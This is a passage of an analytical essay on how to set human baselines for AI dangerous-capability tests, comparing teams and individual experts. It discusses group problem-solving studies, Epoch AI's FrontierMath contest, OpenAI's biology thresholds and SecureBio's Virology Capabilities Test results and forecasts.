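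But strong synergy isn't guaranteed even here. *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, a University of Illinois thesis that used the letters-to-numbers task, found that groups only equalled the best of the same number of individuals. The groups could identify their best member fairly accurately, even without being told the members' earlier scores, and gave that person about twice as much influence as anyone else. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), an earlier study in which people had to work out a hidden rule, found that groups of four did only as well as the second-best of four individuals at reaching correct hypotheses but matched the best at avoiding implausible ones, which suggests that groups find it easier to reject a bad idea than to settle on the right one.

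Groups do much worse when they can't check their answers. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) asked 146 Romanian students to imagine surviving a plane crash in northern Canada and rank 12 items by usefulness, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. Scored against an expert ranking, the groups did about as well as their average member (0.2 points worse) but 5.5 points worse than their best member. On average, groups trailed their best member under all four sets of instructions tested, including one that told them to identify their best member and improve on that person's ranking.

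Part of that deficit may be luck, because the "best" member is whoever scored highest on the day, and high scorers have often been lucky as well as good. Suppose three people are equally skilled, but chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the three scores will be about four points above their true level on average, so a group that performs at that level could trail its "best" member by four points. The same problem affects any human baseline that uses the top scorer in a small sample of experts. Researchers can avoid it by using one test to pick the best person and another to measure that person's performance.

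### Harder problems favour groups, up to a point

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021). They first tested 1,200 people individually. The 828 who returned for the main experiment either worked alone or joined one of 197 groups of three, whose members could talk by text chat. Participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms, given each student's room preferences and rules about who could live near whom. An easy version might have six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Everyone had at most ten minutes per problem.

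The groups' solutions were about 0.13 standard deviations better than those of a randomly chosen individual, but about 0.08 standard deviations worse than those of the person who had scored highest in the first test. Both differences were small, and neither depended on how complex the problem was.

Groups were slower than the fastest individuals on the simplest problems but just as fast on the most complex ones. Almaatouq and colleagues also measured efficiency, the score divided by the time taken. Groups were less efficient than the best individuals on simple problems but more efficient than all of them on the most complex ones.

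This counts as strong synergy only if finishing sooner matters more than using less labour, as it might under a deadline. A group of three people that finishes in six minutes has used 18 minutes of labour, so an employer who pays by the hour would still prefer the best individual.

Because the software recorded every move, Almaatouq and colleagues could see where groups gained and lost time. Groups produced a first solution faster and, on complex problems, also reached their best one faster. But they then spent longer trying alternatives and agreeing to stop. This delay was about the same at every level of complexity, while the benefit of finding solutions faster grew, which explains why groups did relatively better on hard problems. About 14% of the time, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. A leader who could end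 the discussion, or software that saved the best solution so far, might prevent much of this loss.

In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings that teams do better on complex problems apply to other tasks. They collected 102 tasks from published research and had online workers rate nearly all of the tasks' features, such as whether a task has a correct answer and whether people can split it up. They then picked 20 varied tasks, made an easy, a medium and a hard version of each, and randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six.

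Depending on the task, the groups' results ranged from three times worse to 60% better than those of the best individual in a nominal group of the same size. The groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, difficulty and group size, but beat the best individual in only 26%. They had an advantage over the best individual in five of the 20 tasks.

Complexity didn't have a consistent effect. Groups again did better relative to the average individual as the room-assignment problems got harder, but they did worse as the difficulty increased in Whac-a-Mole, a game in which players hit targets as they pop up.

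The most useful predictor of how well groups did was whether the task had a correct answer that people could verify. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words and especially badly at moral reasoning. They beat the best individual at making words from a set of letters but not at writing advertisements. Both tasks call for creativity, but it is easier to agree on whether a string of letters is a word than on whether an advertisement is appealing. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that people often expect groups to be best at ambiguous problems because they combine different perspectives, but that this process is very inefficient and can lead to conflict.

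Groups also did better when members could split up the work. To check that these patterns weren't a coincidence, Hu and colleagues built a statistical model from 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the results for the other five. Its typical error in predicting how groups compared with the best individual was 0.28, versus 0.37 for a model that used a traditional classification of tasks. That is a real improvement, but five tasks is a small test. Since the tasks differed in many ways at once, the experiment also can't prove that groups did better because the answers could be checked.

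Even a team's large lead over the best individual may only reflect extra labour. When asked to think of ways to categorise foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Six people working alone at that individual's level would have produced six times as many if no two had the same idea. This comparison matters for a danger threshold because someone who could recruit a team could also have its members work separately and combine the results.

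### Are some teams better at everything?

Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2010 that groups have a general ability, much as individuals have general intelligence. They gave groups of two to five people a range of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor explained more than 40% of the differences between groups. This "collective intelligence" was only weakly related to members' average or highest intelligence, and more closely related to how well they could read emotions in faces and how evenly they shared the conversation.

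Critics questioned both parts of this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar experiments in 2017 and found that the members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from earlier studies and argued that the data gave little support to a single general factor. Woolley and two colleagues disputed that reanalysis. In 2021, a team that included Woolley combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants and found the factor again. In these data, how a group worked together predicted its collective intelligence better than its members' skill.

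The larger dataset makes it harder to dismiss the factor as a fluke, but its main proponents did the analysis, and researchers still dispute how much individual ability contributes. The factor may not extend to all tasks. Hu and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 21 studies that found collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks, where people can verify the answer or choose between options and have a reliable procedure for reaching it.

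The dispute affects how many teams a developer needs to test. If members' ability explains nearly all of the difference between teams, the developer could predict a team's score fairly well from individual tests. If cooperation matters as much as Woolley and colleagues believe, two teams of equally good experts could get very different scores, and testing only one would give a poor baseline. But collective intelligence only compares teams with one another, so the team with the most of it in a study could still do worse than its best member.

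### From short puzzles to long projects

A months-long technical project differs from these experiments in ways that could make a team's advantage much larger or remove it. Hu and colleagues note that laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, and need minimal training. In organisations, people do specialised work within long projects, and their surroundings keep changing. Hu and colleagues expect that extending their method to such work will be difficult.

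The biggest difference is specialisation. In most laboratory experiments, every member could in principle do the whole task. Lorge and Solomon considered a case where that isn't so. Suppose a problem has two stages, and 15% of people can do both, 15% can do only the first, 15% can do only the second and 55% can do neither. A random group of four has a 48% chance of including someone who can solve the whole problem. If members can split the stages between them, the group's chance of solving it rises to 61%, because it can succeed even when no member could do so alone.

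Teams of real specialists can have a far larger advantage than the 60% in Hu's experiment. Imagine a project with six stages, each in a different field, and six specialists who each have a 90% chance of completing the stage in their own field and a 20% chance in any other. If each specialist does the stage in their own field, the team finishes the project 53% of the time (0.9^6). One of them working alone would finish about once in 3,500 attempts (0.9 × 0.2^5). This example exaggerates the difference, because a real specialist would spend months learning the other fields or ask colleagues for help.

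Such a team is fragile. In the same example, if one specialist's chance of success falls from 90% to 30% while the others' stay at 90%, the team's falls from 53% to 18%. Dividing the work this way turns a project into a conjunctive task. Adding a second specialist in every field would help a great deal, but only if someone could tell which of the two was right.

Recognizing who is right may be harder on a real project than in a laboratory puzzle. A biologist can't easily check a chemist's advice, just as most of the people in Amir and colleagues' experiment couldn't check the winning move. But a long project gives the team time to try a procedure and see if it works, so its members don't need to agree in advance about who is right. Each trial may take weeks, though, so extra people help by running trials in parallel, even if they have no new ideas. A researcher who tests ten possible fixes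 one at a time, at three weeks each, may need 30 weeks. Five researchers who split the fixes between them need at most six.

Almaatouq and colleagues found that coordination costs stayed level while the benefits grew, but their groups had three members and ten minutes, so the finding may not hold for long projects. Over several months, people also have to hand over work, train newcomers and settle disagreements about direction, and this extra work could grow with the size of the project. Long-term colleagues may coordinate better than strangers on a text chat, or they may have learned to defer to the wrong person. The experiments can't show which of these effects is stronger.

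Professionals don't always gain from working in teams. *Effort and Performance*, a paper on group decision-making, cites studies which found that mutual funds run by teams do no better than those run by one manager, and sometimes do worse. Fund managers are experts who work together for years. But the laboratory results would also lead you to expect little benefit from a team in this kind of work, because one manager can do the whole job and it is hard to tell a good investment from a lucky one.

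The experiments provide the least evidence on how a team of typical experts would compare with one of the best specialists in the field, because their "best individual" is the best of a few people, usually students or online volunteers. Suppose a world-leading specialist solves 60% of a set of problems, and five typical experts solve 20% each. If the five fail independently and recognise every correct answer, together they solve 67% and beat the specialist. If half the problems are too hard for all five, and they fail independently on the rest, they solve 46% and do worse than the specialist. Finding out which case is closer to the truth in a given field requires testing the team and the specialist on the same problems. A written test, even one that virologists take in teams, would leave out most of what people gain by dividing up months of laboratory work.

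## How should a team's score be counted?

When several teams take the same test, a developer that wants a single human baseline has to average their scores, take the best one or pool them. These methods can give baselines different enough to change the conclusion about a model, as happened in a mathematics contest the research organisation Epoch AI held in 2025.

### The FrontierMath contest

FrontierMath is a set of 300 problems from Epoch AI for testing the limits of AI models in mathematics. The easiest are at upper-undergraduate level, and the hardest challenge even Fields Medalists. To measure human performance, Epoch AI brought about forty people to MIT and sorted them into eight teams of four or five. Roughly half the participants were exceptional undergraduates, and the rest were subject experts, such as people with a graduate degree in their field or a PhD in progress. Each team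 had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Members could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and 19% on average. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on FrontierMath, solved 22%. The pooled score was 35%. The model therefore beat the average team, but not the best team or the pooled score.

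The average team solved about four and a half problems, o4-mini solved five, and the best team solved six. Together, the teams solved eight, including all five that o4-mini solved. The model's lead of half a problem over the average team means very little, and Epoch AI describes the two as roughly level.

Epoch AI also wanted a baseline for the full benchmark, where 40% of the problems are at research level, compared with about 70% in the contest. It therefore calculated a success rate for each level of difficulty and weighted the rates to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty. It looked separately at eight problems that need no more than an undergraduate background.

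| Whose score | All 23 problems | Reweighted to match the full benchmark | Eight problems needing the least background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 30% | Around 50% |
| o4-mini | 22% | About 37% | Around 50% |
| All teams pooled | 35% | 52% | 75% |

The reweighted scores are not very reliable. Only three of the contest problems were at graduate level, but they account for 40% of the reweighted score, so each is worth about 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a research-level problem. One lucky answer on a graduate-level problem could move a team's score from 30% to 43%.

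When tested on o4-mini, reweighting predicted a score of 37% on the full benchmark, but the actual score was 19%. Epoch AI suspects that the easier contest problems were unusually easy for their level, and doubts the adjustment is any good. If reweighting inflated the teams' scores by the same factor, the real baselines would be about 15% and 27%, though problems that are easy for models may not be easy for people.

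Models have since surpassed all of these scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a separate and harder set of problems that the contest didn't use. The AI company Vellum lists scores of 88% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 73% for Opus 5. It also notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but that can't explain the scores of Anthropic's models. The contest provides no team score to compare with these, but a model that solves nearly all of the harder problems would almost certainly score above 52% on the easier ones. The choice between averaging and pooling affected the verdict only while models scored between the two resulting baselines, which for a dangerous capability is when a developer has to decide about safeguards.

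### Eight attempts against one

In a "pass@8" test, a model makes eight attempts at each problem and gets credit if any is right. The model here had only one attempt, but Epoch AI notes that pooling gives people something similar to pass@8, since each of the eight teams tries every problem.

Pooling the eight teams' answers nearly doubled their score, from an average of 19% to 35%, but the teams mostly solved the same problems. If each team had solved 19% of the problems independently of the others, the pooled score would have been 81%, according to the Lorge–Solomon formula. The teams produced about 35 correct answers in total, all on the same eight problems. On average, more than four teams solved each of those eight, and no team solved any of the other 15.

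Models gain from extra attempts too. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of tasks at the first attempt and 99% within four, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 56% to 69%. A pooled score from eight teams should therefore be compared with a model's score over eight attempts, and the average team's score with a model's score on a single attempt.

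Which of these comparisons is more useful depends on how much a wrong answer sets someone back. Someone attacking a computer system can let a model try hundreds of times, because a successful attack is obvious and a failed one often wastes little time or effort. A score over many attempts is realistic in that case. If each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, the quality of the first answer matters much more.

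Averaging the teams' scores can understate what experts can do. Epoch AI chose its 16 harder problems from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and none of the eight teams had experts in all four. A team without a topologist would probably fail the topology problems, which would lower the average even if every topologist competing had solved them.

Suppose a test covers four fields equally, and each of eight teams has specialists in two of them. Each team solves 40% of the problems in its own fields and none of the others, so the average team scores 20%. A team with all four kinds of specialist might score 40%, twice the average. If four teams cover each field and succeed independently, the pooled score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solves it, is 87%, more than twice the complete team's score.

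A better estimate would count each team's results only in the fields where it has a specialist, which gives the correct 40% in this example. Even that could be too high, because a team of the same size that covered every field would have to spread its people over twice as many fields. Epoch AI estimates 20–30% for the contest problems, between the average and the pooled score.

Averaging can still make sense if the groups that a developer worries about would also struggle to recruit every specialist, because incomplete teams are then the realistic comparison.

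### The best of five and the best of fifty

An extra team can raise a pooled score but not lower it, so the result depends partly on how many teams the organisers invited. Likewise, the top expert's score depends partly on how many experts are in the sample.

Suppose that experts' scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the test measures skill perfectly. If you test five experts chosen at random, the best will score about 62 on average (1.2 standard deviations above the mean). If you test fifty, the best will score about 72 on average (2.2 standard deviations above the mean).

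A score of 62 is higher than about 88% of experts would get. In a sample of five experts, the chance that all five score below 62 is 54% (0.885^5), so the best of them will score above 62 a little less than half the time. In a sample of fifty, the chance that everyone scores below 62 is about one in 450.

A model that scores 67 on this test would therefore beat the top expert if the developer tested five people but lose to the top expert if it tested fifty, even though the model and the profession are the same. If the bell curve holds at the extremes, which is doubtful, the best of 1,000 specialists would score about 82, so even the top scorer among fifty may be well short of the best in the field. A small sample therefore understates how good the best experts are. This is a separate problem from the luck described earlier, which makes top scorers look better than they are.

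The best score among five experts also varies widely between samples, with a standard deviation of almost seven points in the same example. Two developers who each tested five experts from the same profession could easily get thresholds ten points apart.

A percentile does not drift upward as the sample grows. In this example, the 80th percentile is about 58 whether a developer tests ten people or a thousand. A larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. The standard error is about four points with 12 experts and between two and three with 36.

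### OpenAI's percentile and consensus bars

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives these details of the four High-level biology tests described earlier.

| Test | Questions | Experts tested | Bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 322 | 36 | 31% (80th percentile) | 56% | 63% |
| Commonly published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 19 | 54% (80th percentile) | 41% | 45% |
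| Unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 12 | 36% (80th percentile) | 48% | 63% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Not given | 80% (consensus) | 63% | 90% |

OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, but these scores are still a reasonable guide. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that results on the tests for the High threshold got slightly worse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump.

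With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the score of the third- or fourth-best person, so the bar of 36% might have been noticeably lower if one or two strong scientists had not taken part. Astra beat the bar by 12 points, so it would probably still have passed with a slightly different group. A developer that wanted to use the 80th percentile of teams of four would need 48 experts to get the same number of results.

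OpenAI's consensus score works like a vote among experts who don't discuss the questions, so it isn't the score of an interacting team. How it relates to the skill of individual experts depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If 40% of experts answer each question correctly and the other 60% split evenly among the three wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 20% of the votes. The consensus is then always right, although the average expert scores only 40%. If the 60% all choose the same wrong answer, the consensus is always wrong.

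A consensus score can't exceed the pooled score from the same people, because an answer can't be the most common unless someone gave it. But it can easily exceed the 80th percentile, and in the GPT-5 results described earlier it did so by 17 points. The consensus bar is therefore stricter than the bars on the other three tests. OpenAI's threshold gives no reason for this difference, since it is the same for all four tests.

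Astra's result on this test also depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra declined to answer 16 questions, and it scores 63% if those count as wrong and 90% if they count as correct. If you leave them out, it answered 38 of the remaining 44 questions correctly, or 86%, which is still above the consensus. So Astra probably did beat this baseline, unless the questions it declined were much harder than the rest.

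In September, OpenAI was already considering retiring this test and one other. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) has sections on the three tests with percentile bars, but no section under this test's name.

### What has to match

Time, like the number of attempts, can tilt a comparison between a model and people. In the FrontierMath contest, o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. A team of four that divided up the problems had about 47 minutes of one person's time for each, and a team of five had 59. That is enough for one member to attempt each problem properly, but not for much discussion or checking. The contest may therefore have measured individual work more than teamwork.

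Epoch AI thinks it very possible that people would have done substantially better with more time. Giving people and models equal time wouldn't solve this problem, because a model does far more work in a minute than a person. For a danger threshold, it makes more sense to give people about as much time as a real attacker would have. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, recommends this in many cases. But a malicious group might have months, and a developer is unlikely to run a test with forty virologists for that long.

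Money could serve as a common measure. Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, guaranteed each participant $150, so a team of five cost at least $750, or about $33 per problem. If one attempt by a model cost a dollar, the same budget would buy 33 attempts per problem. Comparing the team and the model at equal cost would then favour the model much more than giving them equal attempts, and it would probably be closer to the choice an attacker faces.

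Pay also affects how hard people try. The guaranteed $150 comes to $33 per hour of competition, and the top three places earned prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400. STREAM gives a made-up example of good reporting in which experts earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Bored or badly paid experts score lower, which lowers the baseline and makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The scoring used to award prizes may also have slightly lowered the 19% baseline, which counts every problem equally. Epoch AI gave two points for each of the harder problems, one for each general problem, and an extra point for every field in which a team solved something. A team's first success in topology was therefore worth three points, while a second general problem was worth one. This gave a team that was trying to win good reason to spend an hour on a hard topology problem, even when it could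 have solved two general ones in that time.

Tools can matter more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*. A human baseline of 80% would fall between these results. People need suitable tools as well. Without internet access, biologists have to remember details they would look up at work, so the baseline partly measures memory.

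Scores also depend on whether people get questions that suit them. Epoch AI chose its harder problems to fit the participants' expertise, because it wanted to compare reasoning and thought models were already far ahead in breadth of knowledge. Even so, it had few experts in analysis, a field in which few Boston mathematicians work. SecureBio notes that the experts who provide its human scores often answer only some of the questions.

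This choice can make an average of individual scores resemble a team's score. Imagine four experts, each with a different specialty that makes up a quarter of the test. Each gets 25% of the questions right in their own specialty and 5% elsewhere, so each would score 10% on the whole test. If they answer only the questions in their own specialties, they average 25%. A team of the four would also score 25% if it gave every question to the right specialist and accepted that person's answer. A developer could call 25% the score of a typical expert, even though none of the four could reach it alone on the full test.

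### What the reporting standards require

STREAM, a reporting standard written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, has a minimum and a full-credit level for most items. For a human baseline, the minimum is to report how many people took the test, their qualifications and fields, their scores, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, a developer also has to describe how it recruited and motivated them, how long they typically spent on a question, and how uncertain the scores are. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score.

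STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer that tested five badly chosen experts could get full credit for its baseline by describing them honestly. The description would still be useful, since readers could see that the "top expert" was the best of five.

Much of STREAM's reasoning about baselines comes from work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on comparing models with people. STREAM cites their warning that small samples give noisy baselines, and their advice to use a power calculation beforehand to estimate how many participants are needed to detect a difference of a given size. It also cites them on the need to give participants enough time, suitable tools and good incentives, and on the risk that a shortened test for people may no longer be comparable with the model's. Wei and colleagues also found that reports may describe a model as better than the average human without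 making clear which humans.

Developers don't yet meet these standards consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three reports. OpenAI's card for Astra gives the number and qualifications of the experts used for the ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench baselines, but not how long they had, which tools they could use or what they earned. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, includes piloting a test and calibrating its baselines before using it.

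STREAM's criteria for human baselines don't mention teams, and neither does the advice STREAM takes from Wei and colleagues. This matters for a contest like Epoch AI's, where about forty participants produced eight team results. Someone who calculated the uncertainty as if there were forty independent results would get error bars less than half as wide as they should be. The criteria also don't require a developer to disclose how large the teams were, whether their members had worked together before, which specialists each team lacked, or how members settled disagreements.

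STREAM requires a reason for the choice of summary statistic, so a developer seeking full credit couldn't use a pooled score without explaining why. It would be more useful to publish a grid showing which teams answered which questions correctly, with the questions identified only by number. Readers could then work out the average, best and pooled scores, and see how much the teams' correct answers overlapped, without learning anything about the biology.

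## What happened when models were compared with teams of virologists?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the set of 322 virology questions on which GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Researchers have compared models' scores on the test with those of individual virologists and teams. They have also asked forecasters how much more likely a deadly epidemic would become if a model matched the best team.

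### How SecureBio built the test

Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the organization recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. People without the expertise then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

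The questions cover methods that virologists use for ordinary research but that someone could misuse. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, supported the work through the AI Safety Fund, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each of 36 virologists questions on the methods they said they knew best. They could use the internet, according to eWeek. Even so, they averaged 22.1%.

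Strict marking may explain much of why specialists scored so low on questions in their own specialties. On some of SecureBio's tests, a question lists several statements, and respondents get credit only if they pick out all the correct ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get all five right on only 24% of five-statement questions (0.75^5).

Some of the lost marks may also reflect disagreement about the right answer. The official answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. It also found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer. If some official answers are wrong, a virologist or model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

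### Models against individual virologists

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test, about twice the virologists' average. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and the model outscored 34 of the 36 (94%).

The second comparison is fairer because some virologists had harder questions than others. The choice of comparison can change whether a model passes an 80th-percentile threshold. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) scored 33.6% on the whole test, above the 31% that OpenAI uses as the 80th percentile of experts. But when SecureBio compared it with each virologist on the same questions, it beat only 75% of them.

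Models had overtaken the typical virologist more than a year before o3. According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median expert. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 67% of the experts and OpenAI's o1 beat 89%. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between the models of November 2022 and those of April 2025.

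### What the forecasters said about teams

While SecureBio was testing models, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments what a high score would mean (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. About four in five had a doctorate.

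Participants first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that models had shown the capability by the first quarter of 2026. One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if a model matched the best team. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the generalists' results as similar but gives no number.

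Between December 2024 and February 2025, most participants forecast that no model would reach the bar set by teams of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, so most forecasts were at least five years too late, even though Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist before the survey began. TIME reports that the forecasters didn't know SecureBio was already testing models for this ability.

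Because the forecast was so striking, Williams and colleagues then ran a baselining study comparing models with a top-performing team, and found that models had already matched that baseline. According to the institute's summary, o3 "can already match" a group of top-performing virologists. The summary doesn't give team sizes or time limits, both of which affect how demanding the baseline was.

### What should a team of virologists score?

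The individual results give a rough idea of how well a team could do. The table uses the Lorge–Solomon formula to show how often at least one member would know the answer if each scored 22.1% alone. The last column assumes that half the questions are too hard for everyone and that each member answers 44.2% of the rest correctly.

| Team size | Members independent on all questions | Half the questions too hard for everyone |
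|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 39% | 34% |
| 3 | 53% | 41% |
| 4 | 63% | 45% |
| 5 | 71% | 47% |

o3 matched the best team, so if the teams faced questions about as hard as the full test, that team scored roughly 44% or less. Three virologists who answered independently and always recognised a correct answer when one of them gave it would have scored 53%, well above o3. So either the teams were pairs, or they scored well below what independent members could achieve together.

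A shortfall is likely, because virologists with similar training often struggle with the same questions and can't run the experiment to find out who is right. If three independent virologists adopted an answer only when at least two of them gave it, they would score about 12%.

Specialisation could limit a team's score further. The 22.1% average comes from people answering questions in their own specialties. If each member of a team knew only one specialty, and no two members shared one, the team would still score about 22% on the full test, because only one member could help with each question.

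Choosing the best of five teams raises the baseline again, partly through luck. If all five had a long-run average of 35% and each answered 100 questions, the best would typically score about 40%.

The formula can also convert a model's score into the number of independent virologists who would match it, assuming they recognised every correct answer among them. o3's 43.8% is equivalent to slightly more than two virologists, and Astra's 56% to just over three. Five would reach 71%, more than even the 63% that Astra gets when OpenAI counts its refusals as correct. So models could have outscored a real team of five while still scoring below what five independent experts could achieve by combining everything they know.

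### The scores in 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0% (±0.3 points) on the VCT and refused no questions. It outscored every virologist who had taken the test, which only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done.

The next two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did at least as well against the experts. Astra's 56% in September is 12 points above o3's score, an improvement of about nine points a year, although OpenAI and SecureBio may not have run the test in exactly the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra showed no clear jump in November.

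The dates on which models passed each human baseline are surprising.

| Human baseline on the VCT | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 |
| Best of five teams | o3 | April 2025 |
| Every virologist tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 |

o3 matched the best team while two individuals still scored higher than it, so beating every individual was a stricter requirement than matching the best team. This agrees with the usual finding that teams outperform their average member but not their best one.

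Luck could also partly explain why the best individuals outscored the teams. If 36 equally skilled virologists each answered 20 questions, with a 22% chance of getting each one right, the luckiest would score a little over 40%. The individuals also answered questions in their own specialties, while the teams may have had to answer a broader set and may not have included the two virologists who beat o3. So the order of the last two rows is weak evidence that the best individuals are better than teams. The gap between the first two rows is more informative. A developer that waited for a model to match the best team instead of the median virologist would have acted 14 months later.

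Another of SecureBio's expert tests, World Class Biology, has 96 open-ended questions about advanced knowledge that only a handful of the world's best specialists have. A grader checks each written answer for points it must include and errors it must avoid. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio still places the model in the 100th percentile, which seems reasonable because two answers are too few to show that this expert was better.

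GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5 on this test, getting 63% of the questions it answered right, but it refused to answer about 16% of the test. If refusals counted as wrong, it would have scored about 53%, roughly level with GPT-5.5.

Outscoring the experts on World Class Biology also means less than the name suggests. Each question covers something very few people know, and those people differ from one question to the next. A specialist might be the best in the world on five questions and know nothing about the other 91. A model could easily outscore that specialist overall and still give worse advice on the five questions a project would hire the specialist to answer.

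SecureBio modelled two further tests on the VCT, but without images. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on both, scoring 56.2% on the one about molecular biology and 64.7% on the one about human pathogens that experts considered especially open to misuse. On ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks that a model carries out on a computer, SecureBio compares models with the median expert, whom GPT-5.5 also beat. Saying only that the model "outperforms experts" on all five tests would hide this difference in baseline.

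### What did crossing the team bar prove?

o3 did about as well as the best of five teams of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments on paper. SecureBio suggests that the model had absorbed the consensus of the field from papers, online forums and patents, so that asking it was like consulting many specialists at once. If so, the result isn't very surprising, because the model learned from the writing of thousands of people, while a team can draw only on what its few members know and can look up.

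The result doesn't show how much a person with the model could do in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that tests like this nearly always miss some of the complications of real work and may also miss physical obstacles to making a weapon. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe a shift in SecureBio's own research from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

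After the VCT, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using such models in their work at the time.

o3's result also did not show that the risk had risen fivefold. The forecasters estimated the chance of an epidemic in a world where a model has matched the best team. Some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% presumably reflects the advice that such a model could give an attacker. But a model that matches a team of virologists on a hard test is probably also good at planning, writing code and explaining things to beginners. If it arrived in early 2026, the forecasters, most of whom expected it after 2030, would also conclude that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought.

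Several different capabilities in the other scenarios raised the median expert's estimate by a similar amount, which suggests that forecasters treated them largely as signs of a generally powerful AI. In one scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which is much closer to an actual attack than a high score on a written test. Yet the median expert put the risk there at 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for matching the team. Estimates of such rare events are rough, so this small difference means little by itself. But the influenza figure would probably have been far higher if forecasters had judged only how much each capability directly helps an attacker.

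This makes it hard to say how much the team mattered. The same forecasters might have given 1.5% for a model that beat the best single virologist, or 1% for one that beat the median. Researchers could test this by asking one group of people about several human baselines on the same test. If the estimates rose steeply between the median expert and the best team, there would be a reason to set a threshold at the team's level. If they barely changed, the choice of baseline would matter much less than whether a model had reached expert level at all.

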